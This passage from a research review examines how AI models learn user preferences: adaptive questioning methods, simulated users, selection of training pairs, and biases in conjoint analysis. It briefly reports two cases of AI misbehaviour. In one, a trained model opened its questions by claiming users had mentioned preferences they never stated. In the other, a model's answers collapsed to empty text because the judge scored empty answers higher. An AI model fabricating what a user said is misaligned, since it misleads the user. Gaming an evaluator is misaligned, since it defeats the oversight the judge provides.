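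GATE's win over active learning is weak evidence about how well the methods based on information gain work. The active-learning group saw articles from 15 clusters in rotation, which gave variety but did not use a person's answers to choose the next article. GPT-4 saw the earlier answers, but the method had no check on whether the model used them well.

### When asking makes things worse

A much larger test found that models often interview badly. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) had 21 models solve problems and explain the answers to suit a particular user. For example, a frightened patient might want reassurance and plain words, while a medical student might want technical terms. The models could first ask the user up to five questions. The users were personas written by language models, and on each problem a persona cared about only a few of 20 to 25 possible features of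 an explanation.

Each model answered in three conditions: without asking anything, after asking questions, and with the persona's full profile. The researchers set the first result to 0 and the third to 100, so the score after asking shows how much of the possible improvement the model achieved. A negative score means the answer given without asking suited the persona better than the answer given after asking.

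The scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that made things worse could be higher or lower than 29%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the figure as 29% of "personalization attempts", and later work repeats it as a share of attempts. Six of the 61 negative scores were less than one point below zero. The highest score was only 40, but five models, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, improved on all ten problem sets.

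One likely reason is that the models averaged only about one and a half questions, and those that asked more tended to score higher. However, when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more helped with social reasoning but hurt with maths and science. Catering to preferences also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% to 61.8% when the models were given the profile and to 60.1% when they had to discover it.

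All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may have the opposite fault of asking when they could already act, as GPT-6-Astra often did in the tests by Li, Lin and colleagues.

### CAPE: learning from other people's preferences

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, bring back the explicit calculation. Their system, CAPE, chooses from a fixed list of 15 criteria for each problem, such as humour or formal definitions, and leaves only the final answer to a language model. It works as follows:

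1. Before meeting the user, CAPE studies the complete profiles of other users and learns which preferences tend to go together.
2. For a new user, it starts from what is typical in that population.
3. It asks about one criterion, and the user replies with a number from 1 to 5 or says they have no strong preference.
4. It updates its predictions for all the other criteria, then picks the next question. One version chooses by information gain.
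5. After five questions it predicts the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and passes this to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

The model behind the predictions is a linear regression for each criterion c:

preference on c = β_c · z + noise

Here z records which criteria the user has answered and how, and the weights β_c come from the earlier users. If people who dislike a conversational tone usually want formal definitions, the weight linking the two is negative, so an answer about one changes the prediction for the other.

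In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. One answers 5 and the other 1, so CAPE then asks the first about humour and the second about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences.

The main comparison was with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions. It learned from a single score at the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which of the five questions helped. The trained model often followed a fixed script. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and on the maths problems it never adapted its questions.

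The scores below use a scale like PrefDisco's, where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with the user's true profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama, trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
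| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. But a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone was average scored 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Most of its lead over the other methods comes from knowing what people in this population usually want.

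Choosing questions cleverly helped even less. When Bose and colleagues had CAPE pick its questions at random, it needed six to do as well as it had with five chosen ones. After five questions, random selection scored 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than the best selection rule in each domain, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. The learned correlations mattered more, because they let CAPE infer more from each answer. Without them, it barely improved on the average profile however many questions it asked.

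But those correlations come from PrefDisco's personas, which language models wrote. A model may well write personas who dislike a chatty tone and also want formal definitions, whether or not real people do. If real people's preferences are less strongly correlated, each answer will reveal less about a person's other preferences. CAPE could learn from real people's profiles instead, but someone would first have to collect them.

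### When is a question worth the trouble?

If an average profile does this well, an assistant may often do best not to ask. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study the choice with a deliberately simple model. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, say about places to visit on a trip. There are two types of user with opposite tastes, and each individual departs from their type on any one preference with probability p. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the rest:

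utility = n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

So a question costs the user as much as a wrong guess.

With ten preferences, two equally common types and p = 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of its guesses wrong, for an expected utility of 5. If it asks one question and assumes that the other nine preferences follow the same type, each guess is wrong 18% of the time and expected utility rises to about 7.4. A second question lowers it to about 6.6, because it subtracts another point without making the remaining guesses more accurate. With p = 0.4, even one question lowers expected utility, from 5 to about 4.7, because individuals depart from their type so often that one answer barely helps to predict the rest.

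Now suppose that 90% of users belong to one type, with p back at 0.1. Assuming that everyone is in the majority gives an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question reduces it to 7.4, so the assistant should ask nothing. But the expected utility is 9 for people in the majority and only 1 for everyone else. CAPE's average profile could likewise score 75.5% overall while failing people with unusual tastes.

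Park and colleagues therefore also consider designers who give more weight to the users who fare worst. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with a stronger one, to all ten. But in the two-type model, where each question counts for more, the best number first rises and then falls back to zero as the aversion to inequality grows.

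The simple model assumes that the assistant knows how common each type is and has a fixed list of things to ask about. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tackle the same decision for requests in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model write down several guesses about what the user means and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then proposes some questions, imagines the answer to each question under each guess, and estimates how much better its final response would be. It asks only if

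expected value after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now

This is again a value-of-information calculation, in which a language model supplies the possible answers and scores the results. In the question-answering tests, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, and every word beyond it increased the penalty.

An assistant deciding whether to act now or ask a question can count what the user says next as part of the value of acting. If it only suggests a flat, the renter can reply "too far", which reveals a preference just as an answer to a question would, but if it has already paid a deposit, that correction comes too late. With a small Llama model answering ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it.

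A version of the method that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality when users could not correct it. But with GPT-5.4-mini, that version needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR, as did a simpler rule under which the model asked questions until its uncertainty was low enough. When the researchers set GPT-5.4-mini to think harder instead of using REVOIR's explicit calculation, it asked fewer questions and its answers did not consistently improve.

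The second test was a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also beat an assistant that asked at every opportunity, by about six percentage points. For this result, REVOIR had access to examples of other users' preferences. Without them it scored 49.5%, so information about other people helped substantially here too.

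### The user is often a simulation

PrefDisco, CAPE and REVOIR use a language model to simulate the user. CAPE gives its simulated user a short biography and a list of preferences. The simulated user is told to be consistent, to answer briefly when a question matches the list, and to express no strong preference when it doesn't. GPT-4.1 then scores the assistant's response against the same list, so a high score shows that the assistant recovered the list and wrote a response that matched it.

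This leaves out most of what makes interviewing people difficult. The simulated user never gets bored, misreads a question or changes its mind. A real renter asked about ground-floor flats might realise for the first time that they would hate one, but a simulated renter has no strong preference about them unless they are on its list. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can be noisy, inconsistent or still developing, and that they did not test this.

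A simulated user can also hide an obvious failure. When Bose and colleagues trained a model with a more talkative simulated user, the model began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by preferences the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these false claims, though a person would probably have objected.

Comparisons with real people suggest that simulators can make assistants look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, all dealing with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most simulators were more polite than people and gave more of the details up front. PrefDisco and CAPE keep their simulated users from giving too much up front by telling them to volunteer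 nothing, but this may make them less forthcoming than real people, since a real renter might mention the dog unprompted.

The gap can also affect which method seems to work. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested systems that learn a person's preferred style from their edits to article summaries. After a single edit by a simulated editor, both learning methods beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 real people, one method showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other improved, but only eight people used it, and they seemed to be just cutting sentences. A study with groups this small could easily miss a real benefit, so it is better evidence against trusting the simulation than against the methods.

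Simulators are more useful for broad comparisons. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbots two years earlier, and had GPT-4o imitate each of them using their earlier profile. The imitations ranked four chatbots in much the same overall order as the people did. But they predicted individual judgements, which a personal assistant has to get right, far less well than people's own consistency would allow. The real participants barely preferred a chatbot trained on their own ratings to one trained on everyone's, which fits CAPE's strong results for the average profile. Still, they said they would rather have a system ask about their preferences than infer them from their chat history or demographics.

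Of the interview methods described here, only GATE had real people answering for themselves. Li, Tamkin and colleagues also tried simulated participants, who matched real ones well on articles and emails but not on the moral questions. Even with real people, the study tested only whether GPT-4 could predict other answers those people gave minutes later. Participants rated articles from a title and a short description, and the score did not depend on whether they would have read the articles.

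## Does choosing the questions beat asking at random?

Choosing questions takes computing time and a model of the person. Asking at random needs neither, so it is the right baseline. If researchers change only how the questions are picked, any difference in accuracy must come from that change. Comparing two selection rules with each other, such as information gain and volume removal, can't show whether either is worth using.

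In the best case, choosing helps enormously. Take again the renter who never makes a mistake and whose only unknown is the value of a commuting minute, between $0 and $40 a month. Five halving questions narrowed that range to $1.25. If the assistant instead picks n price points at random, the average remaining range is

$40 × 2 / (n + 2)

or about $11.40 after five questions. It would need 62 random questions to get down to $1.25. But this renter has one unknown, a settled preference and perfect self-control, and real people have none of these.

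### When the assumptions fail

Keswani and colleagues tested how much of the advantage survives when people don't behave as the system expects. They simulated 50 people for each setting, gave them random weights on 3 to 15 attributes, and asked each of them between 5 and 50 pairwise comparisons. They compared three ways of picking the pairs:

- at random
- by looking for the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, which is a form of uncertainty sampling
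- by information gain, using the BALD algorithm

At every step, each active method chose from 1,000 new candidate pairs. All three methods then fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers, and the researchers checked each model's predictions on 1,000 further comparisons. When the simulated people had stable, linear preferences and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

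In the first test, each simulated person changed their preferences once, partway through the questions. Some began to consider only the attribute they had cared about most, as people might do to save effort. Some started with one attribute and later considered all of them, and others switched to new weights. Such changes are realistic, since many participants in a kidney-allocation study weighed the attributes differently from one day to the next.

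With five attributes, information gain recovered well when people's preferences changed. When people dropped all but their top attribute after 10 questions, it was ahead of random again within about 10 more. When their weights changed entirely, it took up to 20. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. Smaller changes did less harm. When people kept four attributes instead of one, both active methods recovered and finished ahead of random.

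Outdated answers hurt all three methods, because the fitted model gives them as much weight as new ones. An adaptive system has a further problem, because it also uses those answers to choose its next questions. Suppose our renter would pay $25 to save a minute. The assistant asks about $20 and gets a yes, then asks about $30 and gets a no, so it concludes that the value is between $20 and $30. Then the renter's employer allows them to work from home most days, and the value falls to $10. The assistant next asks about $25, $22.50 and $21.25. These questions can't reveal the change, because either answer to each would fit a value between $20 and $30. After three noes, the assistant settles on a value between $20 and $21.25.

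If the assistant had picked its last three price points at random between $0 and $40, there would have been a 58% chance that at least one fell between $10 and $20. The renter's no to that price would have contradicted the earlier yes to $20. A system that allows for mistakes would also escape the trap eventually, because a long run of noes suggests that an earlier answer was wrong. But each no is weak evidence of a mistake, because someone who valued a minute at $21 would often give the same answer.

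A system that chooses its questions can do worse than one that asks at random, even if nobody changes their mind. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes an artificial problem in which nearly all the active methods started with a poor estimate from a few examples and kept asking about the same two clusters of cases. Random sampling covered the whole range and did far better.

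Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving older ones less weight. This works only if the designer knows that preferences are likely to shift. If someone's preferences were stable all along, it wastes good evidence.

The second test gave the simulated people preferences that the system's linear model couldn't represent. Some people followed short if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 whatever their exact age. For others, the importance of one attribute depended on another, so a patient's dependents might count for more if the patient was young. A third group used attributes that the system had no data on.

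For the people with if-then rules, information gain was slightly ahead of random after 30 questions when there were many attributes. With few attributes, both active methods did about as well as random or worse. When attributes affected each other's importance, the active methods could still beat random if there were far fewer of these interactions than attributes. Hidden attributes lowered the accuracy of all three methods and narrowed the gap between them. Overall, the methods mostly tied when the model was badly wrong, and no choice of questions lets a linear model represent a nonlinear rule.

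The third test compared two kinds of noise. In the first, people judged the difference in utility correctly but then made a random error, which mostly changed their answers on close calls. Choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing at random even when these errors were large, and at one fairly high noise setting it took the lead after only 20 questions. The near-tie method, which picks the pairs people most often get wrong, lost its advantage as the errors grew.

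In the second kind, people's weights varied slightly from one comparison to the next. Neither active method beat asking at random unless this variation was small. One likely reason is that a system can't avoid this noise by asking better questions. If errors have a fixed typical size, the system can show two flats that differ enough to outweigh the error. But if the weight on commuting varies, doubling the difference in commuting time also doubles the error.

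The two noise tests also differed in how much noise they added. If attribute values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, as the set-up suggests, the same noise setting produces errors about four times as large in the second test. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its kind.

These tests used simulated people, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Keswani and colleagues also mostly broke one assumption at a time, whereas a real person might use an if-then rule, forget it halfway through and misread a question.

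### Random pairs in chatbot training

Training language models on preferences involves far more comparisons than any interview. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting the comparisons helps this training. In the version it used, a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks the better of two. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely, without a separate reward model, and the updated model writes the next round of answers.

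The researchers picked the pairs either at random or by a two-stage rule, and kept everything else the same. The rule first chose the prompts for which the model was least certain what to write. Among the pairs of answers to those prompts, it then chose the ones furthest apart in quality by the model's own implicit estimate.

The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions, and ran each set-up three times. The judges were also AI models, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before this stage of training.

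Selection brought no consistent gain. Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and selected pairs in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and Oh and colleagues call the improvements from selection negligible. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random pairs did better in all six comparisons:

| Task | Judge | Trained model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs |
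| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

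In the three harmlessness rows, selection did at least improve general ability slightly more than random choice did. The models' average score on seven standard tests rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points with selected pairs, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 points with random ones.

Selection was also slow. One cycle of picking pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. That extra time is hard to justify when the judge is a program that can easily label thousands of pairs. If the judge were a doctor comparing medical advice, a few minutes of computing would be worthwhile to save some of the doctor's time, but in these experiments selection didn't reliably reduce the number of answers needed.

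The clearest benefit came in training Gemma-2B to be harmless. With random pairs, its general ability fell by an average of 9.6 points under a judge that specialised in safety and 12.4 points under the weakest judge. With selected pairs, it barely changed. Individual runs varied widely around these averages, and some collapsed completely while others were fine. In one collapse, Gemma's average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%, apparently because the judge rated empty answers higher.

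This protection was unreliable. When Llama-3.2-3B learned instruction-following from the weakest judge, it lost an average of 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With a stronger judge, two other models lost more than 9 points on average whether the pairs were selected or random. Each set-up had only three runs, so one collapsed run can determine the average, and the Gemma result could be partly luck.

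The study tests only one selection method, which doesn't calculate information gain, and uses models of at most 7 billion parameters. AI judges rather than people supplied both the training labels and the win rates, so the results don't show how well either method would have learned what human raters want.

A different selection rule can work much better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then picked two of the answers for an AI judge to compare. They used the results to train a chatbot and measured its gain on four benchmarks. Random pairs improved its average score by about 5 points. Three established active rules, which look for uncertain comparisons or the best answers, improved it by only about 2. Two new rules, which pair an answer that is probably strong with one that is probably weak, improved it by 12 to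 13 points. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

However, adaptivity explains little of that gain. A fixed rule that always paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, and assumed the large model's answer was better, gained nearly 14 points without asking a judge anything. The fixed rule worked badly for training a reward model. In that test, the two new rules beat random pairs by 3 to 6 points, and the fixed rule fell 18 points short of them.

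Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs that looked far apart in quality, but all their candidates came from a single model, so there may have been few large differences to find. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among models of very different sizes.

The success of lopsided pairs also shows that a comparison can be good training data without being an informative question. A comparison with an obvious winner gives the chatbot a clear example to imitate, but almost any judge would pick the same answer, so the choice reveals little about what this particular judge values.

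### Finding the best model for each prompt

Adaptive sampling did better in a task closer to ordinary preference learning. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, wanted to learn which language model people prefer for each kind of prompt, such as maths or role-play, so that a service could send each prompt to the most suitable one. Their system picks two models to compare with a probability proportional to

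p(1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that the first model wins on that kind of prompt. The formula is the same one that motivates uncertainty sampling, but the rule is gentler. An evenly matched pair comes up only 2.8 times as often as a pair with odds of 90 to 10, and every pair keeps some chance of selection. The system also starts with a period of random comparisons, so the first few answers have less power to send it in the wrong direction.

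Roy and colleagues tested the rule by replaying stored judgements. Whenever it picked a type of prompt and two models, the program looked up a matching comparison in the data. They measured how often the system's resulting ranking of the models agreed with the stored preferences:

- On MT-Bench, which has six models and judgements from both people and GPT-4, the adaptive system approached 80% agreement after 100 comparisons. A system that sampled all pairs equally did only slightly better than guessing.
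- On Chatbot Arena, a set of about 33,000 comparisons from a public website, the adaptive system again had a clear advantage.
- On LMArena-140K, a newer dataset from which they used the five models with the most comparisons, neither system did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons.

In the newer dataset, the models may have been too closely matched for broad categories of prompt to separate them. When every pair is close to 50:50, the rule gives them all nearly the same probability of being chosen, which amounts to random sampling. That would explain why it did no better or worse than choosing at random.

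The gap on MT-Bench is surprisingly wide for such a gentle rule, and other researchers should confirm its size before anyone relies on it. Simulations support the direction of the result. Most scenarios had five options, and each run used 1,000 comparisons. The adaptive rule came closer to the best recommendations than equal sampling did. It kept an advantage even when no set of utilities could have produced the simulated choices. In that version, the system chose its questions by estimating the odds for each pair separately, without relying on a single utility function. Three older active rules sometimes did worse than equal sampling.

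These judgements came from many people, so the test shows that adaptive sampling can find what a crowd tends to prefer. An assistant that interviews one renter gets far fewer answers and can't average out that renter's changes of mind.

### When choosing is worth the trouble

Choosing questions helps most when answers are scarce. As answers accumulate, random questions eventually cover everything that matters, and the advantage shrinks. Roy and colleagues saw a large difference within 100 comparisons, whereas Oh and colleagues drew on 10,000 prompts for each task and used automated judges, which don't tire. The cost of each answer matters as much as the number of answers. A company that pays specialists for each comparison gains much more from choosing well than one that uses a cheap AI judge.

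For chosen questions to beat random ones, the system must also have a lot left to learn. If it already knows what most people want, even a random question may fill in much of the rest. This helps explain why CAPE needed only one extra question when Bose and colleagues had it ask at random. Oh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result, which is that language models learn so much before preference training that almost any reasonable set of comparisons will steer them.

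The system's model of the person also has to be roughly right. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found that the bias from adaptively chosen questions grew as the model became more wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) found that, with a badly wrong model, a selection rule did worse than random sampling when it weighted informative cases far more heavily than typical ones. The model doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning still worked when a few attributes interacted, and it coped well with mistaken answers to close calls.

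Finally, people's preferences have to stay stable while the system asks about them. Small or early changes are tolerable if there are few attributes, but a large change late in a complicated interview can make an adaptive system perform worse than one that doesn't adapt its questions.

It's hard to meet all these conditions at once. A renter might put up with ten questions, few enough that careful selection matters. But ten answers are also too few for the assistant to discover that the renter ignores any commute under half an hour, or changed their mind after the fourth question. The assistant could mix in some random questions to check its predictions, but each one would add back a question that careful selection was meant to avoid.

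## Can the choice of questions distort what is learned?

Adaptive questioning loses its advantage when preferences shift or the system's model of them is wrong. It can also misjudge someone whose preferences are stable and perfectly linear, because the system uses earlier answers to choose each question, and those answers contain errors.

### Errors that pick the next question

*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) studied this problem in Sawtooth's adaptive conjoint analysis program. The program shows respondents two products and asks them to rate on a numerical scale how strongly they prefer one to the other. It picks two products whose estimated utilities are as close as possible.

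Hauser and Toubia use a model with only two features to explain the problem. Suppose our renter would pay $60 a month for a balcony and $40 for a dishwasher. The assistant first asks how much more the balcony is worth than the dishwasher. The true answer is $20, but the renter misjudges it by $30, equally often in either direction. The assistant then shows two flats that differ only in the feature that looks less valuable, because that pair looks closest in value. Assume the renter answers this second question accurately.

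- If the renter's first answer is $50, the dishwasher looks less valuable. The assistant asks about it, learns that it is worth $40, and adds $50 to get $90 for the balcony.
- If the first answer is −$10, the balcony looks less valuable. The assistant asks about it, learns that it is worth $60, and adds $10 to get $70 for the dishwasher.

Across the two cases, the balcony estimate averages $75 and the dishwasher estimate $55. Both are $15 too high, which is 25% of the balcony's true value and 38% of the dishwasher's. If the assistant had always asked about the dishwasher second, its balcony estimate would have been $90 or $30, which averages to the correct $60. The bias arises because the choice of second question depends on the error in the first answer. Hauser and Toubia prove more generally that whenever errors are large enough to sometimes reverse the apparent order of the two features,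 both weights come out too high, and the smaller one is further off in proportion.

Software that searches many pairs for the smallest estimated gap tends to find pairs whose gap it has underestimated. This has been called a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often someone who overestimated the prize. The respondent's answer is then larger than the software predicted, so on balance the software raises its estimates.

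Hauser and Toubia measured this effect with more features by simulating 1,000 respondents with identical preferences about ten features of a laptop bag. The true weights ran from 10 to 100, and the errors in the answers averaged zero. After 20 questions chosen by Sawtooth's selection rule, the estimates averaged 11.8 for the weight of 10 (18% too high) and 111.6 for the weight of 100 (12% too high).

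The inflated weights made people look less willing to pay for the most important features than they were. Price had one of the smaller weights, so its estimate was also 18% too high, and dividing by it made the estimated dollar values of those features too low. The most valuable feature, a "boot", was worth $150, but the estimates implied $142. A manufacturer who relied on them and could add the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

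To confirm the cause, Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers. The bias disappeared because the questions no longer depended on the errors in the data. It also disappeared when the program chose at random from a set of suitable questions instead of looking for the closest pair.

The results were less clear-cut with real respondents. In a study of an actual laptop bag, 80 people answered questions chosen by Sawtooth's adaptive rule and 88 answered a fixed set. The average weights were about 40% larger in the adaptive group, and the weight on size was five times as large. The estimated value of a handle was $28 in the adaptive group and less than $16 in the other, so a company planning to charge $20 for one would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two groups.

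The winner's curse probably explains only part of these gaps, since it produced a bias of just 12% to 18% in the simulation. The two groups contained different people, some weights were lower in the adaptive group, and small weights did not show a significantly larger proportional increase. The adaptive questions also drew noisier answers, with an estimated error 16% larger than with the fixed questions. This counts against the common belief that close pairs make people think harder.

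Pooling answers from different people can create a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose renters' values for a balcony and a dishwasher each range evenly from $20 to $80, and nobody makes mistakes. The assistant asks each renter directly about only the feature they value less. Their answers average $40, although the average value of each feature is $50. In a simulation with ten features, pooled estimates were 41% too low. CAPE, which starts from what is typical in a population, avoids this bias because it learns from other users' complete profiles, but a service that built its averages from earlier adaptive interviews might not.

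Hauser and Toubia describe the effects as modest. The winner's curse and the loss of precision are about as large as the ordinary error in people's answers, so they should change only decisions that depend on very exact estimates. They are also easy to avoid. The polyhedral method showed a bias of at most 1% with numerical ratings, and a version that asks people to pick an option showed no relative bias. Most of the comparison systems described so far ask for picks, but Hauser and Toubia tested only one such method.

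### Can the analysis ignore the problem?

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, accept that the bias exists but argue that analysts can ignore it. They repeat the argument in an essay in Sawtooth Software's conference proceedings (2008). In their own simulation, each person answered three questions, and the third depended on the first two answers. The estimated weights averaged 1.20 and 2.41, when the true weights were 1 and 2.

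Those averages describe what would happen over many imagined repetitions of an interview. An analyst has only one set of answers and wants to know which weights could have produced it. For an interview with two questions, the probability of everything after the first question is

P(answer 1 | w) × P(question 2 | answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, w)

The middle term does not depend on the weights w. Once the software has the first answer, its rule determines the second question, so the term equals 1 whatever the person wants. It drops out of Bayes' rule, and the analyst can treat the questions as if someone had written them in advance.

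If the assistant knows that the renter's answers are always off by $30 and that the dishwasher is worth $40, then the $50 answer means the balcony is worth either $60 or $120. Which value is more likely depends on what the assistant already believed about balconies, not on why it asked about the dishwasher. The earlier estimate of $90 is the midpoint, which is the right average only if the two values are equally likely.

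The argument has three requirements:

- The software must choose its questions only from recorded answers. An interviewer who had also seen the renter's private wish list, and let it guide the questions, would break this condition.
- The analysis must include every answer that influenced a question. Hauser and Toubia's simulation of 1,000 respondents left out the initial ratings that Sawtooth's program used to choose its pairs, according to the technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*.
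- The analysis must use a likelihood, meaning the probability of the answers given the weights. That requires a response model, and the model has to be right about how people answer.

The reply also depends on how one thinks a statistical method should be judged. Someone who judges it by its average result over repeated studies will still see a bias. Liu, Otter and Allenby agree that such averages are useful for designing a study before any data are collected.

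This argument often doesn't apply to interviews by language models. GATE meets the first requirement, but GPT-4 predicted people's judgements without an explicit likelihood, so it may not have allowed for errors correctly. A chatbot that kept only a summary of the early answers could also fail the second requirement.

### Numbers that pull the answer

A response model usually assumes that asking a question does not change the person's preferences. But any yes-or-no question about a price has to mention a number, and people's later answers tend to move towards that number. This is called starting-point bias, a form of anchoring.

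Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, measured this bias in an online survey of 1,494 people in Spain, of whom 1,184 passed the quality checks. Respondents chose between their present life and one with perfect health but less money to spend. The first offer cut their spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random. The second offer made the cut larger or smaller depending on their answer, and then they named the exact amount they would give up.

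The amounts respondents stated shifted by roughly 29% to 43% of any change in the first offer. The second offer had no statistically clear effect, but its effect is harder to measure because the offer depends on the first answer, and therefore on the preference itself. Burone and Leitner had to adjust for this statistically. About a third of respondents named an amount that contradicted their yes-or-no answers, and were then asked to explain or correct it. An assistant that narrows down a price by repeatedly halving the range relies entirely on such yes-or-no answers.

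Suppose our renter would pay $15 a month to shorten the commute by a minute, and a first offer pulls the renter's answers 30% of the way toward it. An assistant that opened with $20 would estimate about 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 = $16.50, and one that opened with $30 would estimate about $19.50. For a flat with a commute 25 minutes shorter, the two estimates differ by $75 a month. Asking more questions would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the shift.

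*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high and low anchors separated people's answers by 0.825 standard deviations on average. This means a typical person who saw the high anchor gives a larger number than about 80% of those who saw the low one. The effect remained large after a correction for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. However, the results varied widely between studies and covered many kinds of judgement besides preferences. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to answer well. Neither exception fits a flat-hunting assistant well, because a price from the assistant looks like a hint about the market and the renter isn't paid for accuracy.

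The order of the questions can also affect the answers, and adaptive interviews make this harder to correct. Researchers can shuffle the questions in a fixed survey, so that order effects roughly cancel out across respondents. In an adaptive interview, renters who hate commuting see a different sequence from those who don't, so an analyst can't easily separate the effect of the sequence from the difference between the renters. If Burone and Leitner's result holds more widely, the opening question matters most, because it sets the anchor and determines what the system asks next.

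### Does asking change what people do?

Questions can affect people's behaviour as well as their answers. In one study, 26% of students who had been asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not been asked. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people about a behaviour increased it by 0.24 standard deviations on average. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from half to about 60%. The effect was 0.34 for consumer behaviour, but there was none for risky or undesirable behaviour. Asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended to do had an effect of 0.12, which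 was not statistically different from zero.

A question may affect people's behaviour by bringing an existing attitude to mind, making them uncomfortable about falling short of their own standards, or leading them to imagine the behaviour and so find it easier to do. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations.

Small studies with large effects were too common, which suggests publication bias. When the researchers adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the average effect fell to 0.15. The effect was smaller in the field (0.17) than in the laboratory (0.38), and it shrank with time after the question.

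*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), a stricter review, found an even smaller effect. It included only randomised trials about health, 43 of them with about 104,000 participants. The average effect was 0.06, which would raise a share of 50% to less than 53%. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues concluded that the effect is probably real but small, though they acknowledged that publication bias might account for it. They point out that the effect was 0.07 in the trials with the lowest risk of bias. Still, the registered trials give good reason to expect almost no effect from a typical health questionnaire.

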